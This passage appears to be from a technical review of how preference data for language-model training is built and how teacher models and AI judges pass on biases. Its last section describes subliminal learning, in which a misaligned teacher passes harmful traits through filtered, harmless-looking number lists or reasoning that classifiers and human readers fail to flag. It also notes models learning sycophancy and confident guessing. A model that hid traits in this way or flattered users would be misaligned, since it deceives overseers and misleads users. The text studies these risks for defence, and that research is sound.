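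The best source of answers may change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that the kind of preference data a model needs depends on its stage of alignment, though its experiments concern general alignment, not safety. If a student already refuses almost every harmful request, ordinary sampling will rarely produce useful rejected answers, so they have to come from another source.

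## Building pairs that differ in quality but not in authorship

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, anything that identifies the writer also predicts the label. Curci and colleagues weakened that link by using a pool of models to generate answers, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered out pairs with large differences in length. Other developers make both answers from the same text, or at least with the same model, so that fewer features besides quality distinguish them. For example, if an edit corrects a sum and leaves a bulleted list alone, the list appears in both answers and can't predict the label.

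### Revising the student's own answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The student answers a prompt. A stronger model then receives the prompt and the answer, and improves the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

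In the earlier question, a train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. Suppose the student writes that 14:40 to 16:40 is 2 hours and 16:40 to 17:05 is 35 minutes, so the trip takes 2 h 35 min. An ideal reviser would change 35 to 25 in both places and leave the rest as it is. If the stronger model had written a new answer instead, the correction would be one of dozens of differences between the two answers.

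Real revisers do more than that. In an example from the CLAIR paper, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and dropped the student's closing question. Turning the original answer into the revision takes 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 for two separate answers from the student and 1,607 for a new answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The revisions are therefore only slightly closer to the originals than a second attempt by the student would be.

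The teacher's wording can therefore still reveal the label. Suppose the reviser adds a stock phrase to 20% of answers and never removes one. By the accuracy formula for spurious features, the phrase predicts only 60% of labels, but when only one answer in a pair contains it, that answer is always the chosen one.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested CLAIR directly against strong-over-weak pairs. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the student, and built four datasets:

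- the student's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions preferred (CLAIR);
- the student's answers with new GPT-4 Turbo answers preferred;
- two answers from the student, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge;
- existing answers from other models, with UltraFeedback's own judgements.

Every run made 18 passes over its data. The first two datasets cost about the same to generate because each needs one answer from the student and one text from GPT-4 Turbo per prompt, although a reviser also has to read the student's answer. The main test was MixEval-Hard (June and August 2024 versions), a set of difficult questions with known answers.

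With DPO, students trained on revisions scored higher than students trained on new GPT-4 Turbo answers, by 5.3 points on the June version and 7.2 points on the August version, averaged over all 18 checkpoints. The teacher, prompts and loss were the same, so this is good evidence that the extra differences in strong-over-weak pairs do harm. Overtraining does not fully explain the harm, because even the best checkpoint trained on the new answers had lost 5.0 points on the June version, and the first checkpoint had seen the data only once.

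Wang and colleagues found no comparable loss of general ability with GPT-4o as the teacher, but they used multiple-choice tests. The result also applies only when the teacher's answer is always preferred to the student's, because a judge labelled the pairs that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took from outside models, regardless of which model wrote each answer.

### Anchored preference optimization

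Under DPO, the student's own judged answers beat the revisions by 2.2 points on the June version and tied with them on the August one. CLAIR's advantage appeared only with a different loss, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call anchored preference optimization (APO).

They argue that a preference label leaves out something training needs to know, which is whether the chosen answer is better than what the student already writes. If the chosen answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, a student whose own answers deserve 9 may get worse by moving towards the chosen answer. APO therefore has two versions. Write $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, each multiplied by $\beta$ as in DPO:

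$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

APO-zero is for chosen answers that are better than the student's. It raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. APO-down is for chosen answers that are worse than the student's. It lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more.

DPO always gives equal weight to the upward push on the chosen answer and the downward push on the rejected one. APO-zero gives each push its own weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is 0.25 when that answer's probability has not changed and shrinks as the probability moves in either direction. If training has driven $r_r$ to −3 while $r_c$ is still 0, DPO gives both pushes a weight of 0.047. (With $\beta=0.1$, a 300-token answer reaches −3 if the log-probability of each token falls by 0.1.) APO-zero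 gives the upward push a weight of 0.25 and the downward push 0.045, so further training mainly makes the chosen answer more likely.

In APO-down, by contrast, the two terms at first pull the chosen answer equally hard in opposite directions, so only the rejected answer gets a net push. At $r_c=0$ and $r_r=-3$, the downward pull on the chosen answer has a weight of 0.25 and the upward pull 0.045. Neither version guarantees the intended result, because the two answers share the student's parameters and a push on one also moves the other.

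The table shows the average change on the June version of MixEval-Hard, in points.

| Chosen over rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the student's answer (CLAIR) | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Better over worse of two student answers, judged | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Better over worse from other models, judged | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer over the student's | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

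The first and third rows support the argument. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions should be better than the student's answers, and APO-zero worked best on them. In the data with chosen answers from other models, about 80% of those answers came from models weaker than the student, and APO-down worked best. The wrong version can perform much worse, as APO-down did on the revisions.

APO-zero should also have suited the new GPT-4 Turbo answers, but it lost 2.72 points, and 12.02 on the August version. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers gained 0.49 and 2.73 points. The student improved when it imitated GPT-4 Turbo's answers but got worse when it was trained to prefer them to its own. Geng and colleagues found the reverse with weak chosen answers.

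CLAIR's headline result is a gain of 7.65 points, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. That figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the same test, so the average gain of 2.93 points is a safer guide. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, training on CLAIR pairs with APO-zero gained 5.1 points, while training on the student's own judged answers with APO-down gained 7.6. Training on revisions also lengthened the students' answers by about 520 characters. CLAIR clearly beats the teacher-over-student design here, but its lead over judged student answers depends on the benchmark.

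Developers also use APO with strong-over-weak data. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes APO training on answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the same two models that generated the answers in the Olmo 3 pairs. The prompts came from EngGPT2's own SFT data.

### Planting an error in a correct answer

A developer can also start with a good answer and damage it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* with a method called RISE.

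1. The student writes five solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. One correct and one incorrect solution form an ordinary pair.
2. The same model edits each step of the correct solution to introduce an error, by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens.
3. A filter removes edits that changed too much text.
4. The student trains on the ordinary pairs together with one to three planted pairs per problem. Each planted pair contains a single step, and the correct steps before it serve as context.

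The train question shows how this differs from CLAIR.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision: "16:40 to 17:05 is 25 minutes, so the trip takes 2 h 25 min" | The student's attempt: "16:40 to 17:05 is 35 minutes. The trip takes 2 h 35 min" | The number, the result that follows from it, and the reviser's rewording |
| RISE | The student's correct step: "16:40 to 17:05 is 25 minutes" | The same step after the edit: "16:40 to 17:05 is 35 minutes" | One digit |

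The planted pair is cleaner, and both sides come from the student. But the CLAIR pair corrects a mistake the student made, while the planted error may be one it would never make.

RISE raised Qwen2 7B's score on GSM8K from 85.4 to 88.4 and on MATH from 52.2 to 59.9. Training on either planted pairs or ordinary pairs alone gave about 58 on MATH, so both kinds contributed. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the remaining errors, they found that RISE reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms, two of the planted error types, while training on ordinary pairs alone did not. Qwen2's accuracy fell when they used more than one planted pair per problem. RISE also did not help a 72-billion-parameter student on the AIME competition, where small slips are not the main obstacle.

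Delta Preference Transfer, which Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from One Another*, presented at a mathematics workshop at the ICML conference, applies the idea to transfer between models. Models often have different strengths, so the model that supplies the answers need not be stronger overall than the student. It writes an answer, which becomes the chosen one, and then a version with one of three local failures, which becomes the rejected one:

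- a contradictory inference after a correct start;
- a conclusion that comes too early;
- correct mathematics with an invented outside justification.

The method uses no judge or reward model. Su and colleagues report that it improved mathematical reasoning in a Qwen3 4B student and matched or beat existing transfer and distillation methods. The student may still learn from differences in length rather than quality. An answer that stops early is shorter than the original, so a dataset with many of them would teach the student to prefer longer answers, although invented justifications probably add text and would have the opposite effect.

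Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, show that training on planted errors can carry over poorly to natural ones. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to notice and fix errors that a program had inserted into worked solutions. For multiplication, the program could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own errors. Yet a Gemma model that recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors recognised only 20% of natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, a Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. The researchers also prompted language models to write more realistic errors, but the models often pointed out the mistake or made an implausible one.

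That experiment tested imitation and self-correction, not preference pairs. In RISE, planted pairs did about as well as sampled ones on problems where the student made its own errors, so the mismatch seems to matter less when the aim is only to make errors less likely. Lee and colleagues provide some further support for focusing on the rejected answer. In their pairs from a single generator, scores on science questions were slightly higher when the rejected answer was wrong (57.1 to 57.3) than when it was right (56.6 to 56.7), whatever the chosen answer. Their larger gains outside mathematics came from widening the gap between generators, which is difficult when one model writes both answers.

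Very similar answers also increase the risk of likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces the problem to pairs that the model represents in similar ways, and finds that training can shift probability to answers with the opposite meaning, such as from refusal to compliance. The paper's recommendation to use sufficiently distinct pairs seems to conflict with the case for minimal edits, but both can be right if minimal pairs need a loss that keeps the chosen answer likely, as CLAIR needed APO-zero. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses APO-zero for this reason, on pairs that differ by one phrase or token. RISE instead adds an SFT term whenever the correct answer becomes less likely than it was before training, which improved its MATH score by about half a point.

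### One model under two instructions

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gets both answers from one model by adding a short note to the prompt. One version of the note asks for a harmless response and the other asks for a harmful one. The model answers both prompts, and its answer to the first becomes the chosen answer. The two notes have to be almost identical in form so that the answers differ in the intended quality and little else.

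Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning on LLaMA 7B, a base model without alignment training. They trained a comparison student on pairs that LLaMA produced by answering the same prompts twice under a neutral instruction and then judging its own answers. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD student's answers to the comparison student's in 85% of cases, and human raters clearly preferred them too. When LLaMA 30B generated and judged the data instead, the human ratings were level and GPT-4 preferred the RLCD student in 48% of comparisons. The researchers did not compare their pairs with strong-over-weak ones.

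In a further test, a LLaMA model relabelled the RLCD answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model as judge, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons on requests for help. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, the share was 47% on requests for help and 36% on story outlines. Labelling by instruction was most useful when the judge was poor, and judges have improved a great deal since 2023.

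The instruction doesn't guarantee that the intended answer is better, either. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) makes this objection and has the model score both answers as a check. Two answers from the same model can also differ in style. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the untrained LLaMA model named an alkaline battery, while the student trained for helpfulness wrote more than 100 words. A model told to be unhelpful presumably writes shorter answers, so length would predict the label here too.

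### Sampling from the student

The simplest way to remove the difference in authorship is to sample several answers from the student and use a judge or an answer key to separate the good from the bad. Both answers in a pair are then on-policy, and neither contains another model's wording. Wang and colleagues compared datasets built from the same prompts and found that this method produced safer students than preferring GPT-4o's answers did. The pairs still reflect the judge's own preferences, however, and a weak judge can be worse than none. The reward model that Yang and colleagues trained on LLaMA 7B's judgements agreed with people on only 36% of harmlessness pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

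Repeated sampling is also expensive. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts include both a correct and an incorrect answer is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

If the student attempts a problem five times, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer is 94% when it solves the problem half the time, but 41% when it solves it nine times in ten. In the second case, the developer generates about 12 answers for each problem that yields both, whereas CLAIR and RLCD need two texts per pair. The developer also has to sample new answers for each new student.

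Xu and colleagues found that sampling more attempts per problem produced pairs for more problems but lowered the trained student's accuracy. They suggest that most of the added problems were ones the student almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

Small students pose a further difficulty, according to *ReAlign* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), because their own samples are seldom informative and answers from stronger models make training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore train a small reviser to improve the student's answers, a variant of the CLAIR idea that doesn't need a large model for every revision.

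## The teacher's biases and errors in the student

A teacher can pass its faults to the student by writing the answers that training makes more likely, or by judging which answer in a pair is better. Even when a single model writes both answers, most pipelines use another model as the judge. Most of the measurements concern judges, because researchers can test a judge without training anything.

### Order, length and presentation

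Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open model families from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs.

Gemma's two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, conflicted in 78.8% of pairs. Uncertainty alone can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ in either order, its verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first with probability $q$, they conflict with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. On this simple model, Gemma's conflict rate means it chose the first answer about 88% of the time, regardless of content.

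Newer judges mostly show less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many more verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped than when the same prompt was sent again. The difference was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, both older judges, and at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lukassen and colleagues also found position bias in all eight typed decision models they tested. These models return a probability for each option instead of text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge.

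Order also affects scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that controlling for order effects in a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge. When a judge's ranking of a pool of answers determines the preference data, each such change would make a different answer the chosen one.

Developers can shuffle the order of the answers so that position errors affect both models equally. If a pipeline always shows the stronger model's answer in the same place, those errors can consistently favour one model.

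The evidence on length is less consistent. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 judges, though it tested them on only one benchmark with one rubric. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to judge the better answer less favourably when it was padded.

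*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, after controlling for which model wrote it. The eight judges were recent models, and the answers were to real questions from doctors. A longer answer to a medical question may well contain more useful information, so this isn't a pure measure of bias. Recent judges seem to recognise padding but still reward thoroughness, and the answers they choose will tend to be longer whether or not this is bias.

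Formatting had a larger effect. When Soumik gave judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, four of the five preferred Markdown, by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Tone also affected the 2026 judges, which often stopped preferring a better answer after GPT-4 Turbo rewrote it to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

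### A judge's own family

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. Comparing the ranks that different judges gave the same answer separates favouritism from quality. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

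Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by between 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 1.7 in its own rankings and 4.7 in the others'. Naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard.

Familiarity may explain part of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues had judges rate answers from another model in their family, never their own, and still found that a family received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge, with roughly twice the probability per token. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could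 make the text both more predictable and more highly rated. An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (2025), also found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the reported self-preference is confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. As a baseline, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge voted for it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline.

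Some of the remaining self-preference was large. On MMLU questions that Qwen 2.5 72B had answered wrongly, it voted for its own answer 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduces this bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped in some cases and made others worse.

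Confusion doesn't easily explain the medical rankings. An unsure judge would tend to place answers near the middle of the list, at about 4.5. That might raise the Qwen models' answers, which usually came near the bottom, but it would not lift GPT-5.6 Sol's answers from the middle to the top. Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol applies different standards from the other judges and writes answers that meet them. Its rankings may be right, since physicians have not finished checking them. For preference data, the reason matters less than the result, which is that the labels favour one family's way of answering. UltraFeedback could have the same bias, because GPT-4 judged a pool that included its own answers.

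### When one family makes the data and grades the result

A student can pick up enough of its teacher's manner that a judge related to the teacher favours the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used SFT to train copies of the same base model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against each other.

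Their score compares how two judges rate the same student. Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. For two teachers A and B,

$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right),\qquad \bar w_A=\frac{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}{2}$$

with $\bar w_B$ defined in the same way. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

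With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score fell as the teacher and the judge became less closely related.

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score after SFT |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3%, in two versions |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

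The effect was close to zero for both students tested when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but it was 16% or more in every comparison involving Gemini.

All of these students learned by imitation. When Li and colleagues used DPO instead, the score dropped to 5.2%. This is their only result from preference training, and in that test the teachers just labelled pairs of answers. In a strong-over-weak pair the teacher also writes the chosen answer, so leakage could be higher, but Li and colleagues didn't test that case.

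The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, and were right only 30% to 53% of the time when asked. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style before judging reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was worse in smaller students and on subjective questions, and weakest in mathematics.

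A biased judge can therefore distort both training and evaluation. It tilts the training labels towards its own model family's habits, and then a related model grades the student and counts those habits as improvement. Zephyr's chat results had this weakness because GPT-4 judged both the training data and the student's answers. Li and colleagues also looked at Vicuna, a series of open models trained on ChatGPT conversations. AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which uses human votes. This is consistent with the same bias, though three models are too few to show much.

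A developer can avoid the second problem by grading with a judge from an unrelated model family or with a test that has an answer key, such as GSM8K. Neither method corrects the labels the student was trained on.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

A judge's mistakes matter if they consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose people would choose the shorter answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and two judges each mislabel 20 of the pairs. The first judge errs at random, so it reverses 12 of the 60 pairs that the shorter answer should win and 8 of the other 40. The second judge's 20 mistakes all favour the longer answer.

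| Labels from | Shorter answer wins, per 100 pairs | Best margin for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | +0.41 |
| Judge with random errors | 56 | +0.24 |
| Judge with errors favouring length | 40 | −0.41 |

The last column is the margin at which the DPO loss would be lowest if length were all the student could learn. Random errors weaken the preference but don't reverse it, so the student can still learn it from enough pairs. The second judge does reverse it, and more data makes the student more certain to learn the wrong preference. With 100 pairs, that judge's figure of 40 is uncertain by about 10 either way, but with 10,000 pairs by only about 1.

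Experiments support the first half of this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of how well such models rank answers. With half the labels replaced, it scored 0.757, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also reports stable results under one form of systematic shift in the labels, so systematic errors don't always do harm.

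The second half rests more on argument. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns tired or otherwise affected human raters, argues that errors in a consistent direction survive ordinary training and that more data does not reliably remove them. *DeDPO* (2026) compared a model's labels for generated images with people's labels and found that the disagreements followed patterns. Corrections designed for randomly flipped labels don't fit such errors.

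Adding some human labels doesn't solve the problem either, as Xia, Xia and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). If a developer adds 500 human labels to 10,000 from the second judge, the shorter answer's share rises only from 40% to 41%. Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it.

### Faults in the teacher's own text

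SFT trains the student to copy the teacher's answers, including their faults, so a teacher that repeats a false story in 30% of its answers on some subject will tend to produce a student that does much the same. In preference training, a false story is like any other feature of the answers, such as bulleted lists, in that only the difference between how often the stronger and weaker models use it matters. If the weaker model also repeats the story 30% of the time, training gives the student no consistent push towards or away from it. But if the weaker model more often admits that it doesn't know, and repeats the story only 10% of the time, training favours the story.

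By this reasoning, a teacher paired with a student from the same developer should pass on fewer of the errors and opinions it shares with the student than a teacher paired with an unrelated student would pass on. This is an inference from the DPO loss, and nobody appears to have tested it directly for political or cultural slant. It also assumes that both models express the slant equally often, but a larger model may do so more consistently.

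Mistaken identity is the easiest fault to find. If Qwen3 32B introduces itself as Qwen in a chosen answer, the student learns to call itself Qwen. The Olmo 3 developers filtered only the chosen answers for such claims, so any that remain are in rejected answers, and training pushes the student away from them.

Political slant is harder to search for, because it can lie in what an answer leaves out or in which view it presents as normal. The Olmo 3 developers filtered their SFT data to remove reasoning traces that reflected Chinese political values, which at least shows that they considered the risk real. Such a filter catches explicit statements, but not an answer that gives one side of a dispute three paragraphs and the other a sentence.

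The best evidence that preference training can pass on the behaviour of the model that wrote the preferred answers comes from refusal habits. Both Olmo 3 Instruct models moved towards Qwen3 32B's balance between refusing and answering, but their data also included pairs ranked by a judge, so this isn't proof.

The student can learn flattery from the teacher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's stated views helped to predict which answer people preferred, and that reward models sometimes chose a persuasive, agreeable answer over a correct one. A teacher trained on such preferences may write agreeable answers. If the weaker model contradicts the user more often, labels that always favour the teacher's answer reward agreement. But the weaker model could equally be the more agreeable of the two, and then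 the same labels would discourage flattery. A developer can check which model is more agreeable by putting false claims into a few hundred prompts and counting how often each model goes along with them.

Teachers can also mispredict what readers like. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked the answers to each question by votes. When they asked models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Real votes were more closely related to feeling and memorable expression, and had a weak negative relation to explicit reasoning. Votes are a poor measure of correctness, and many chatbot users do want the reasoning. Still, a student trained to prefer such answers would learn the models' version of an engaging answer, which differs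 from what these readers voted for.

### Imitation and confident guessing

A teacher's answers can harm a student even when they are all true. Suppose the prompt is a question about when a minor composer was born, and the teacher correctly answers "1781". A student that has never learned the date can learn from this example to answer such questions with a year, stated without hesitation. Given the same question about another obscure composer, it then makes up a plausible year. Conversely, a teacher that answers "I don't know" may teach a student that has learned the date to withhold it.

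In an early study of imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers often rated the students' answers as highly as ChatGPT's own. On targeted tests of knowledge and ability, however, the students closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

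That result describes student models from 2023 and doesn't show that imitation always fails. Later reasoning models have learned a great deal from a teacher's worked solutions, which contain the steps as well as the conclusion. The narrower claim about unknown facts has better support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether the model could already answer them correctly. In this study, which also used SFT, the model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them it made more errors on questions it could previously answer.

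The closest test for preference training is *FLAME* by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in which a Llama 2 model wrote biographies with and without retrieved reference text. The biographies written with references were more accurate, so the researchers used them as the chosen answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. DPO on these pairs made the model less accurate when it had to write without references. The student had no access to the facts that made the chosen answers true, and apparently learned to supply more detail of the same kind. Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment suggests that supplying the knowledge beforehand isn't enough, because a difference in style can still spoil the training.

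Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing, since a guess is sometimes right. A judge that marks down admissions of ignorance as unhelpful would have the same effect on preference labels. Leakage was greatest in the smallest students, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because a small model may be able to learn only the features that recur in every answer, such as format.

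None of these studies trained a current student on ordinary strong-over-weak pairs and then measured how often it guessed. A developer could test this by sorting factual prompts by whether the student can already answer them correctly, training on each group separately, and counting wrong answers and "I don't know" responses on new questions.

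## Traits passed on through data that looks harmless

A developer can search a teacher's answers for false stories or a stray "I am Qwen" and delete them. That doesn't help with subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026. Their experiments used SFT, but later work has found related effects in preference data.

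### Owls in number sequences

The basic experiment has five steps.

1. Give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
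5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* version, students based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

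Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the student still became misaligned. The same thing happened with written reasoning on mathematics problems, even though they kept only what was correct and looked harmless. Students of ordinary teachers did not become misaligned.

The filters might have missed something, so Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify it, gave models labelled examples to learn from, and read many of the answers themselves. None of this reliably revealed the trait. In a later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers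 from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

### Why the starting point matters

A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences through lists of numbers to students based on the same model, but not to students based on Qwen 2.5. Transfer between different GPT models generally failed too, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues think came from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the particular weights the teacher and student share, not on any general meaning in the numbers.

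Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A linear approximation gives the intuition. Let $u$ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For some unrelated input, let $w$ describe how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by $w\cdot u$, and a training step that reduces this difference moves the student in proportion to $(w\cdot u)\,w$. The part of that movement that lies in the teacher's direction is

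$$u\cdot\big[(w\cdot u)\,w\big]=(w\cdot u)^2\ge 0$$

Take two weights, with $u=(1,2)$ and $w=(3,1)$. The outputs differ by 5, so the student moves in proportion to (15, 5), and the dot product of (15, 5) with $u$ is 25. If the input had the opposite effect, $w=(-3,-1)$, the difference would be −5, but the student would move in the same direction. Only an input with $w\cdot u=0$, such as $w=(2,-1)$, has no effect. Number lists can therefore pass on a preference for owls, because the same weights affect both the numbers and the preference.

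A student that starts from different weights has a different $w$, and most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to the trait. The product can then be positive or negative.

The theorem covers one small step, whereas real training takes many steps on sampled text. A student can also move towards its teacher without changing any of its answers. The principle extends beyond language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a teacher's outputs, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits even though the training used no pictures of digits and none of the outputs that name a digit.

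The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition slightly more loosely, as base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes an apparent exception, in which favourable views of Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, cite follow-up work that found faint traces of these preferences in the text, which people and language models could often identify. Some of the transfer between families may therefore come from visible bias that the filters missed.

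### Mixed replications and harder traits

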